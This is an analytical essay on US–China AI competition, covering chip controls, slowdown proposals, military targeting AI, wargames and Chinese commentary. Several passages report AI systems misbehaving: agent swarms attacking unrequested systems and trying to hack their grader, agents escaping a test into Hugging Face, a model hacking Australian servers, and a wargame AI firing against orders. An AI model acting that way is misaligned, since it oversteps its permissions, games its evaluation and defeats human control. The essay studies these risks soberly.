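The case for making China dependent on American chips has a serious weakness. As The Wall Street Journal points out, Beijing does not subsidize its own chipmakers so that it can rely on America's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observes that China's drive for a domestic supply chain began long before the chip controls. The Chinese government had already signaled that it would make companies keep using Huawei's products and let foreign chips fill the gaps. The New York Times similarly argues that China has the motivation to make the best chips but lacks the technical ability. The slow start to H200 sales supports the skeptics, because Nvidia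 cannot make Chinese companies dependent on it if their government will not let them buy much.

Denying China chips has problems too. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. The rules at the time covered chip sales but not remote use. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this loophole, but the Senate had not acted by May. In earlier Senate testimony, Tarun Chhabra (2025), who worked on the controls in the Biden White House before joining Anthropic, said that the Biden administration had not moved decisively or rapidly enough to protect America's lead.

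Much of this disagreement depends on when superintelligence will arrive. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* explains why. If superintelligence is close and requires chips that only America has, delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage, so a blockade makes sense. If it is far away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and the blockade gives Huawei a captive market in the meantime. The article leans toward selling chips to China because AI progress seemed to have stalled. Mythos and the faster progress of 2026 are strong evidence against that judgment. Croucher adds that if AI systems are starting to do AI research, they need chips for it, so each chip that reaches China is worth more than before.

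In November 2026 a scandal at Nvidia gave opponents of chip sales new material. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive after reports of extramarital affairs, including an alleged one with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. He admitted being unfaithful but did not confirm the details. A US intelligence memo suggested that she may have been a Chinese recruit, though the Trump administration had not reached that conclusion. Beijing called the claims a smear, and Megaspeed denied that its chips had reached China, according to Croucher.

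In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) used the episode to argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China. By December 3, AEI's *The Biggest Casualty of the Nvidia Scandal Is China* (2026) was discussing Huang's possible return. His private life has little bearing on whether selling chips to China is wise, but a purchase revealed the same month has more. Northwestern Polytechnical University, a military-linked institution that Washington has blacklisted since 2001, bought two H200s in October and rented access to more. Two chips cannot train a frontier model, but the purchase suggests that the ban on sales to blacklisted buyers is easy to evade.

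### How an American lead would look from Beijing

The thought experiment in The Times's editorial also works in reverse. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks Americans to imagine that China is ahead and about to build superintelligence. The author expects that Americans would sooner go to war than let their country fall under a totalitarian AI, and argues that China's leaders, who understand the power of superintelligence, have the same reason to fear an American lead. The essay assumes for the sake of argument that American superintelligence would be perfectly obedient and in the right hands, so the security dilemma it describes does not depend on AI going wrong.

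Advocates of the race have two answers. Amodei's promise to share the benefits in science and medicine is meant to make an American lead less threatening. Anthropic also expects an overwhelming lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance. Such deterrence might work once the lead is large, but it does less to stop China from acting before then, as Ferguson fears. Beijing would also have to believe that a country trying to put it permanently behind would share the benefits.

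Robert Wright, who writes the NonZero Newsletter, asks whether American dominance would be a good thing even if America won without a war. He grants for the sake of argument that China's political system makes a Chinese win worrying, but he would judge the two countries by how they treat other countries as well as by how they govern themselves. In February 2026 he listed American attacks that he considers violations of the United Nations Charter, including the invasions of Grenada in 1983, Panama in 1989, Iraq in 2003 and Venezuela in January 2026, and the air attack on Iran in June 2025. China, Wright writes, has not launched a military assault on a sovereign nation since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. He doubts that a visitor from another planet would automatically trust America with dominance over the world.

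The history is a little too favorable to China, whose forces killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988. It may also be a poor guide to the future, because for most of the period since 1979 China lacked the means to fight far from its borders. Its restraint therefore does not show what it would do with overwhelming power. Still, Wright exposes a weakness in the third step, which compares the two countries almost entirely by how they treat their own citizens. Someone in Caracas or Tehran might reasonably care more about how the two countries treat foreigners.

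Some critics doubt even the domestic comparison. In *Why I Don't Care Who Gets the Chips*, Valdes-Rodriguez (2026) argues that the line between a free America and a repressive China has blurred on surveillance, political prisoners and crackdowns on the press. But a difference remains, because Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, can still vote out a government that abuses AI.

That difference is central to the race-to-win reply, but Amodei does not think elections are enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he warns that AI could let a democratic government escape its own controls. A fully automated army of drones, for example, might obey an unlawful order that soldiers might refuse. He wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures, and stronger protection against AI surveillance. These are good safeguards against tyranny at home, but they only partly answer Wright, because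 a democracy can follow its own rules and still start a war that other countries consider illegal, as the United States did when it invaded Iraq with congressional authorization.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

The claim that a lead makes AI safer assumes that American developers would use it to slow down. But they also compete with one another, and a wide lead over China does not ease that pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that by the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if it became necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

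America's lead did not prevent accidents either. Amodei cited an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Less severe incidents happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

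In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that America would keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. That depends on the size of the lead. If the United States were 18 months ahead, its companies could delay by a year and still be ahead. If it were only several months ahead, they could not, unless China also slowed down or fell behind for lack of chips. China could also use the delay to catch up by distilling models that American companies had already released.

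Others in the race-to-win camp rejected the idea. Leavy (2026) states the objection in the title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Croucher tried to keep both aims by urging America to build faster, guard its chips more closely and use the larger lead to work on safety. This plan is coherent, but it needs someone with the authority to decide when the lead is large enough. Otherwise, each company can always argue for waiting a little longer before it slows down.

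By November, Amodei had partly moved away from the fifth step. He still opposed letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, but he wanted the United States to pursue safety coordination with China without waiting for a commanding lead or loosening export controls. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also acknowledges that being ahead "accelerates the field", even for a company that wants to set a good example.

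The same essay proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which Amodei had said in January 2025 might make a temporary American lead permanent. If American companies accept the limits, the lead will be safer to hold but easier for China to close.

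## National-security columnists on AI in war

National-security columnists write about software that armies already use to find and strike targets, while Amodei and Altman write mostly about the military power that better AI could bring. Many of these columnists also want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they worry that faster weapons could start a war neither country wants.

### David Ignatius on the race and on Ukraine

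David Ignatius of The Washington Post wrote *What If the United States Loses the AI Race Against China?* in September 2022, a few weeks before Washington announced its chip controls. The column describes a study by a group that Eric Schmidt led and financed. In the study's scenario, China captures trillions of dollars from new technologies, draws America's allies into its orbit, annexes Taiwan and cuts off the supply of microelectronics.

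Ignatius took the warning seriously but didn't fully believe it. He pointed out that China's growth was slowing and its government had mishandled the technology sector, and concluded that it was hard to say whether America was losing. He also reported critics' complaint that Schmidt's remedy, more public money for technology, would subsidize companies like Google.

Three months later he went to Kyiv, where Palantir, an American company that makes software for armies and intelligence agencies, demonstrated its targeting tools. In *How the Algorithm Tipped the Balance in Ukraine*, he concluded that Russia probably could not win against brave troops who had such systems. He told Beijing to "think twice" about attacking Taiwan, which he thought would also be harder than China might imagine.

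Russia had still not won three and a half years later. The lesson for Taiwan is less certain. Ukraine received much of its targeting data from NATO advisers outside the country, over satellite links that Russia could not match. China has far better technology than Russia, and its navy could cut Taiwan off from resupply.

### From sensor to strike

The system Ignatius describes works in five steps:

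1. Sensors collect data. Palantir estimated that about 40 commercial satellites passed over the Ukrainian city of Kherson every 24 hours. Some carry radar that works through clouds, and others detect the heat of artillery fire. Drones and spies on the ground add pictures.
2. Software puts the data on one map and looks for targets. It can learn to recognize a Russian T-72 tank in drone video, much as other programs recognize a face.
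3. The software compares the available weapons and suggests one with the right range and power.
4. A person approves or rejects the suggestion. According to Time, Palantir's platform requires the user's confirmation.
5. The weapon strikes, drones check the damage, and the result goes back into the system to improve later predictions.

The Pentagon began developing its own version, Project Maven, in 2017. Google was the leading contractor at first but withdrew in 2018 after its engineers protested. By late 2022, companies were competing to supply the best detection models, and the government chose a new set every month, as Ignatius reported in *A "Good" War Gave the Algorithm Its Opening, But Dangers Lurk*. Palantir now supplies the Maven Smart System, which by 2024 combined more than 150 live data feeds, according to a Washington Times article (2026) on Katrina Manson's book about the project.

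Once software does the first three steps in seconds, human approval becomes the slowest part of the process. Commanders then have a reason to shorten the approval, especially if they think the enemy already has.

### What the Iran war showed

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) writes that in the first 24 hours the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The average does not show how long anyone spent checking a target, because many teams work at once and planners choose some targets well before a war.

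Citing Reuters, Hudson (2026) wrote in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. In March the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. Keating (2026) reported in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* that, according to American officials, Anthropic's Claude was also widely used during the bombing.

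On the first morning of the campaign, American forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at least twice. The strikes killed between 175 and 180 people, most of them girls between 7 and 12, according to *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026). Within days, journalists asked whether Claude had chosen the school. Baker considers this the wrong question because the campaign's targeting ran on Maven.

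Keating, a senior correspondent at Vox, calls the strike a targeting mistake but wrote in June that it was not clear whether Claude or Maven had played a role in it. Maven played a part in almost all the strikes, so it was probably involved in this one, but that does not establish that an algorithm proposed the school or that a person with more time would have caught the error. To find out, investigators would need to know what data the planners had about the building, how the building got onto the target list and who approved it. Hudson complains that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for such a disaster.

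Commentators drew conflicting lessons from the wider war. By late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and the few oil tankers passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again, even with AI's help. In *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict*, South China Morning Post columnist David Dodwell (2026) is more concerned about the dead, warning that AI lets armies kill more people, more quickly and more cheaply.

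Charles Ferguson, a technology investor and documentary filmmaker, argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) that the United States should have won its war with Iran but lost because its forces used too little AI and depended on expensive aircraft and ships with human crews. He believes tens of thousands of AI-enabled drones a day could have destroyed most of Iran's military assets, protected American bases and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open.

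His evidence comes from Ukraine, which uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. The drones cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties, and he writes that Russia can no longer advance. This is better evidence for his claim about protecting bases and ships than for his claim about winning, because Ukraine has mainly used its drones to stop an invader. More than 13,000 strikes and the death of its leader did not make Iran give in, and it is not obvious that more strikes would have.

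The Ukrainian example applies better to Taiwan, where American forces would help stop an invasion. The United States is already developing fleets of cheap drones to do this. But Charles Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026, while a Pentagon plan from December 2025 aimed for 300,000 military drones by 2027. He regards China as the most obvious beneficiary of this kind of warfare, although it lacks combat data to train its systems because it has not fought a war since 1979.

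### How a Taiwan crisis could get out of hand

A wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution showed how an AI system could make a crisis worse. Keating and other participants, mostly congressional staff and China specialists, played the generals who advise Xi.

In the game, the United States announces that it will sell Taiwan anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles. China responds with huge military exercises, and Washington sends an aircraft carrier to exercise nearby with Australian and Japanese forces. A Chinese maritime militia fires on an American helicopter, though nobody dies.

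The commander of the Chinese ships then asks to switch on a new AI hub that can tell friend from foe, coordinate the defenses of every ship and fire faster than any human could. The hub was 95 percent accurate in tests but has never been in combat. Keating's team turns it on but requires a human order before it can fire. A few days later it malfunctions, fires on an American vessel anyway and kills several soldiers. American politicians demand revenge, US ships begin patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Trump is close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan.

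With 95 percent accuracy, the hub would have only about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of classifying 20 ships and aircraft without a mistake, assuming its errors were independent. A person who checked each result could catch some mistakes, but the hub would be most useful when there was no time to check.

The malfunction was scripted into the game, so it is not evidence of how likely such an accident is. The players' choices are more informative. Every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became, but in the script this did not prevent the disaster.

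In this example, people had days to respond after the first shot. If the American ship had also had an automatic defense, the two systems might have exchanged fire before either captain understood what was happening. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and the Dow Jones index fell nearly 9 percent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, whereas ships sunk in an exchange of fire would be lost permanently.

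An AI system that works well could also cause escalation. James Acton, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told Keating that if better AI let America win a war over Taiwan quickly, China would be under pressure to use nuclear weapons right away. This complicates Ignatius's message to Beijing, because an American advantage in targeting may discourage China from starting a war but gives it less time to accept defeat if a war starts anyway. That advantage could also encourage the kind of early Chinese move that Niall Ferguson fears.

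Experiments with chatbots give mixed evidence about whether AI advisers would make leaders more aggressive. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had leading models play the heads of two fictional nuclear powers. He calls the results "sobering" in *Shall we play a game?* (2026). Axios reported in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that nuclear weapons featured in 95 percent of the 21 simulated crises. After one model used them, its opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. In another experiment, published in War on the Rocks, AI players avoided war in the first two rounds, even after the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons.

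Caution can also fail to deter an attack, as it did in a Taiwan war game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024). One American team relied on AI and another on people. The human team gave up two small islands near the Chinese coast but sent escorted ships through China's blockade and declared an attack on a US satellite an act of war. China backed down against the human team but invaded when it faced the more cautious AI team. A less aggressive adviser is therefore not always safer, though a single game cannot show that firmness works.

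### Faster adoption and human control

Marc Thiessen, a Washington Post columnist, wants the United States to keep up its pace of AI development. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, Thiessen (2026) argues that the United States could always have closed a missile gap with the Soviet Union by building more missiles, but that a country that falls behind in self-improving AI may never catch up. He takes this argument from Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons.

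DeepSeek's success is one reason to doubt that a lead in AI must be permanent. A better model does not automatically produce a better army. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that AI takes up only about 1 percent of the US defense budget and that the real competition is over which military can learn to use it.

Charles Ferguson also wants faster adoption, and he dismisses broad arms control because software is easy to hide and inspectors could be spies. He makes an exception for cooperation to stop AI from accidentally triggering a war. He also argues that only AI can react quickly enough to an attack by 10,000 drones, but the more decisions governments give to such systems, the more chances there are for the kind of accident he wants to prevent.

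The most widely accepted limit on AI in war is human control over nuclear launch. Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024, and the US defense act for fiscal year 2025 calls for keeping a person in the loop. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for the rule. An enemy could feed an AI system false data, and nobody has any data from nuclear wars to train it on.

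ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* calls the US–China agreement on human control of nuclear weapons only a starting point, because early-warning systems could still use AI. A president whose only information is an AI-generated warning has the final say but little reason to reject the warning. Keating raised the same problem on the Lawfare podcast, asking what a human in the loop means if "the human is getting all their information from AI".

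A human in the loop also has to be willing to overrule the AI. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question AI's recommendations. China's military newspaper has promised for years that AI will not replace commanders, but Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the military can keep that promise.

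Crisis hotlines are an older remedy. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. During that crisis, a Soviet submarine captain who could not reach Moscow nearly fired a nuclear torpedo. In the Hoover game, a direct line would have let Xi tell Trump within minutes that the shot was a malfunction. Trump might not have believed it, but he would have had another explanation to consider before retaliating.

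A hotline would be useless in a "flash war" that ended before anyone could use it. Scharre proposes "circuit breakers" for that case, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. At sea, software might limit how many times each system can fire before a person must authorize more. A stock exchange can impose a halt on every trader, but neither navy would want to be the first to stop shooting, so each government would need some confidence that the other's weapons had the same limits.

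### Alex Capri's appeal to the middle powers

Alex Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school, doubts that Washington and Beijing will restrain themselves. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, which the South China Morning Post also published, describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Racing can give America an advantage if China holds back, and it keeps America from falling behind if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race, although both would be safer if neither did.

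Capri wants a coalition of "middle powers" to step in. Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries would form its core, with important roles for Australia, Canada and Japan. They would build well-funded safety institutions, agree on common rules and share tests of AI systems. His model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, whose member countries pool money and equipment under a treaty. The coalition would also negotiate directly with the American AI companies. Because of its members' alliances and their distrust of Beijing, it would work with those companies before turning to China.

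One advantage of the plan is that it can begin without permission from Trump or Xi. A respected testing center could find dangerous flaws that both countries would want to know about, and a neutral host could keep their experts talking during a crisis.

It is much less clear how the coalition would restrain either military. By Capri's figures, the United States and China together accounted for more than 70 percent of global AI investment in 2025 and 80 percent of breakthrough research. Most of the middle powers also rely on American technology companies for critical infrastructure. Capri cites the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as groundwork, but that treaty excludes national defense. CERN runs experiments and has no authority over any country's weapons.

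The Netherlands and Japan have leverage because their companies make machines that advanced chip factories need. So far they have used it mainly against China, at Washington's urging. To change the incentives in Capri's prisoner's dilemma, they would have to be willing to use it against the United States as well, and Capri's preference for working first with Silicon Valley suggests that they would not.

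### Why loss of control gets less attention

Ignatius did ask, in December 2022, what would happen if algorithms took control, "making decisions for reasons they can't explain, at speeds that humans can't match". But this was one question near the end of a long report, and his only answer was that democracies must be constantly vigilant.

Part of the difference is in the labels. The AI hub in the Hoover game fired against its operators' orders, which is a loss of control. National-security writers discuss it as escalation because they are most interested in how the two governments respond. They write much less about a system that keeps pursuing its own course and resists attempts to stop it.

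The columnists' sources may also affect what they emphasize. Ignatius learned about targeting from Palantir, whose chief executive approved the demonstration, and about the AI race from Schmidt. Thiessen relied on the president of an arms company. Charles Ferguson discloses stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and many AI start-ups. According to Transformer, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI took out a full-page ad in The Washington Post in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". The Financial Times' *Could America win the AI race but lose the war?* (2025) calls the idea of an apocalyptic battle with China "part delusion, part lobbying tool for Silicon Valley".

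Familiarity with how states blunder into wars explains these columnists' fear of escalation better than commercial interest does. Commercial interest can help explain the fear of falling behind, but the fear of escalation is bad publicity for anyone selling autonomous weapons. The columnists can draw vocabulary and remedies from the Cuban missile crisis, but they have no such precedent for an AI system that escapes its makers.

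Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, argues in *The Code War* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that the United States and China are racing to build an intelligence that neither understands and probably neither can control. He wants them to cooperate on rules, and like Mundie, he would use an AI to keep other AI systems in check.

In September 2026, it became harder for national-security writers to say that loss of control happened mostly in laboratory tests, while the strikes in Ukraine and Iran were real. On the second day of Xi's visit to Washington, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert, in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), used the case to argue for guardrails against a war that nobody wants. Australia, an American ally, could ask Washington for an explanation. If the servers had belonged to China's military, Beijing would have had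 to decide whether to believe that no American had ordered the attack.

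## How Chinese and Hong Kong writers answered

Friedman quoted no one from China in his main columns of 2025 and 2026, and advocates of an American lead mostly judge Beijing by its conduct. Chinese writers have answered both. Some suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way to hold China back. Some describe AI as a public good that all countries should govern together, through the United Nations and a new organization in Shanghai. Others argue that the danger is real and that the two countries share it. These views are compatible, and a November 2026 essay in a party journal combines them.

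### What each group can print

The Communist Party controls the mainland press. Qiushi ("Seeking Truth") is the party's theory journal, and Global Times is a more combative newspaper under the People's Daily, the party's main paper. Their writers can attack American policy and warn that AI is dangerous, but they cannot criticize Xi or blame party policy for any of the danger.

Mainland scholars and some retired officials and officers also write in English for foreign readers. They can treat China as one party to a negotiation, with its own interests and calculations, but they rarely call a settled Chinese policy a mistake.

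Columnists at the South China Morning Post, Hong Kong's leading English-language newspaper, have more freedom than mainland journalists. But Hong Kong's national security law makes it a crime to ask a foreign country to impose sanctions on China, so none of them could safely join the New York Times editorial board in calling for tighter American chip controls. Alibaba, one of China's leading AI developers, bought the paper in 2016.

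### Safety talk as containment

Before Xi's September visit to Washington, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that talks on AI safety could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Catherine Thorbecke, who covers Asian technology for Bloomberg Opinion, explains in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that Washington had already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and that Chinese officials feared it would use AI safety in the same way. She also quotes Xi, who said in July that the world must keep AI under human control but opposed "placing one country's security over that of others."

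Amodei provided the best evidence for this suspicion on September 12. In the same essay where he urged AI companies to slow down, he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking machines out of China, and to stop Chinese companies from smuggling chips or using foreign data centers remotely, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. He expected these steps to slow China enough "to widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", a line that Global Times quoted to criticize him in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

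A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its true agenda was "to attempt to curb China's AI development", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI as 'Cold War'* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering, as The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported.

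The editorial was accurate about chips, since Amodei had written that he wanted to slow China's progress. But that does not show that his safety argument was a pretext. A slowdown would have restrained American companies first, including his own, and some Americans attacked it for that reason. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium.

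Qi (2026), in the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, cites Chinese experts who believe that both American camps want to contain China and preserve "US technological hegemony". On this view, the United States is trying to contain China whether it slows AI development or speeds it up. If the charge fits every possible American policy, it cannot help Beijing tell a hostile proposal from a useful one.

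Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by calling for restrictions on China while admitting that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. This is not strictly a contradiction, since Washington dealt with Moscow on similar terms during the Cold War. But it is hard to persuade Beijing to accept Amodei's offer, because Beijing would have to help slow AI down while Washington worked to keep China behind.

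Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) makes a better argument. While the chief executives called for restraint, their companies were adding computing power, building new models, preparing to sell shares and trying to shape the rules. This is a good reason to doubt that the calls would change much. It is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone.

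According to the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *Çin, yapay zeka gelişimini yavaşlatma önerisini "Soğuk Savaş taktiği" görüyor*, the editorial also warned that shutting China out of global AI innovation would clearly raise the risk of losing control of AI (translated from the Turkish). Presumably the idea is that two separate AI industries would each have to learn from their own accidents. The argument is plausible for withholding accident reports and security methods, but less so for withholding chips, because a laboratory that is short of chips will find it harder to train the most dangerous models.

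A few days before the editorial, Global Times reported that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the report, which relays their fears without attacking them. The editorial's attack came after Amodei combined a similar warning with a request for chip controls.

### What Chinese scholars say about chips and rules

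Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong province, expected little from the September talks except "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times. Chen argued that Washington would not compromise on export controls and that it wanted global AI rules that would leave other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an English-language analysis of Trump's visit to Beijing in May, contains better evidence for this complaint. It quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who said that America could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". He also said that the United States would put its best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official who read this could reasonably suspect that the talks were partly about who writes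 the rules.

Even so, the Fudan scholars favor the talks. Bessent had proposed a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Friedman had asked for something very similar the week before the summit. The scholars call the idea "a mutually acceptable narrative of shared threat" and point out that it shifts attention away from military competition and spying between the two governments. This makes an agreement easier to reach, but it would leave each government free to use the same models against the other.

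The Fudan scholars also discuss chip sales, a subject Friedman avoids. The United States had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies, up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived. Trump said this was because the Chinese "chose not to" buy them. The scholars reply that the American conditions put buyers off. Washington wanted a share of the revenue and required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese worry that someone might tamper with them or install a backdoor.

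The Shanghai scholars then concede part of Trump's point. They write that the delay also reflects "China's own strategic calculations", and that China is unlikely to build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies it considers insecure. Better terms might have increased sales, but they probably would not have made China dependent on Nvidia. This concession weakens the American case for selling chips to keep China reliant on American technology.

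The Fudan analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. But chip sales are a better test of trade policy, because Washington could sell China every chip it wanted and still do nothing about dangerous models, or sell it none and still be serious about preventing accidents. Thorbecke argues the opposite, that neither government should trade chip access for safety promises, because "existential risks can't become bargaining chips." Keeping the two subjects separate would let safety talks survive the next trade dispute, but this is difficult because Beijing regards the chip controls as proof of what Washington really wants.

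### AI as a public good

China's 2025 action plan calls AI an international public good. Qing Yuan (2026), probably a pen name, develops the argument in the Qiushi article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Citing the World Bank, Qing Yuan writes that a few developed countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital. Most developing countries lack the computing power and the data in their own languages to build models, so they have little influence over the rules and must adapt to what others decide.

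The World Bank's first figure is hard to reconcile with a Stanford count that the Fudan University scholars cite, in which American companies released 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies 30. The World Bank's number may be older or use a broader definition. The gap between rich and poor countries is real either way, but in AI models China is now on the richer side.

Qing Yuan wants the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization to help countries align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards. According to the essay, the organization was founded in Shanghai in 2026 as China's response to appeals from developing countries, often called the Global South. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. Poorer countries would receive computing power,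 training and inexpensive applications.

The plan offers these countries practical help, which the American debate rarely does. A government in Africa or Southeast Asia gains little from a race to superintelligence, but it could use a model that works in its own languages and training for its engineers.

The plan is a weak way to control dangerous AI. Qing Yuan gives the new organization no inspectors and no power to punish anyone. The essay also defends each country's right to choose its own form of regulation and opposes imposing a single model. Like this plan, Mundie's wiki of national laws is both attractive and weak because governments can join without giving up anything that matters to them.

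Qing Yuan also complains that too many bodies already deal with AI and coordinate badly, and that certain countries bypass the United Nations to form exclusive "clubs". A new organization based in Shanghai adds another body. Whether it also becomes a club will depend on how much say its other members get.

Chinese companies have lent some support to the idea of AI as a public good by releasing their models' weights. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), contrasts this with the closed models of leading American companies. Anyone who follows the license can download Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 Pro or Zhipu's GLM-5.3 for free. Zhou writes that they cost a fraction as much to use as comparable closed American models, in some cases less than a tenth. Zhou acknowledges that the contrast is not absolute, because Meta released an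 open-weight model in August.

Model weights fit the economist's definition of a public good well, because one person's copy does not leave less for anyone else, but the chips needed to run them don't fit that definition. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need 2.8 terabytes of memory, roughly the capacity of 20 H200 chips. A university in a poor country can download the model for free but still lack the chips to run it.

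Open weights proved useful for defense in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Hugging Face investigated the break-in with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, after more restricted American models proved less useful. But criminals can also change an open model and pass it on with little oversight.

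### The argument in Hong Kong

In *US aims to dominate AI but China's open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026), the South China Morning Post's editorial board took China's side on open models and dismissed American officials' "tired accusations" and threats of sanctions as signs of fear. The board was presumably referring to distillation, since Bessent had said a week earlier that the administration was finding evidence that Chinese models were built on American ones. Calling the accusations tired does not refute them, but the board has a point about the effectiveness of sanctions, which cannot recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

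In *China's Confucian AI vs America's oligarchic version* (2026), Alex Lo, a columnist for the paper since 2012, addresses the claim that AI is safer in American hands. Lo compares the two countries on work rather than political freedom. Lo credits Chinese officials and employers with a sense of social responsibility, and describes American "tech bros" as happy to take AI anywhere as long as they come out on top.

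Lo cites the mood of young Americans as evidence. Students at three universities booed graduation speakers who praised AI. American technology companies had announced more than 123,000 job cuts by early June, up more than 65 percent from a year earlier. Since 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen 13 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development.

Pointing to American job losses is a reasonable reply to writers who assume that America's lead would benefit ordinary people, but those losses are not evidence that Chinese workers fare better. In 2023, unemployment among young people in Chinese cities reached 21.3 percent, and the government then stopped publishing the figure for several months. A full comparison of how the two countries treat their citizens would also have to include the surveillance in Xinjiang.

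Other Chinese commentators accept that there is a race. In *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, Laura Zhou (2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or risk a decline in power that could even change the balance with Taiwan. This is close to a Chinese version of the race-to-win argument. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, told a panel in June that China's advantage "was never about building the largest model" but lay in its many factories and other places to use AI.

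### The Qiushi essay and the shared danger

In the same essay that promotes the new organization, Qing Yuan describes some more familiar dangers and then warns with unusual bluntness that frontier models "already show signs of escaping human constraints" (in translation). Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even pose major risks to human survival.

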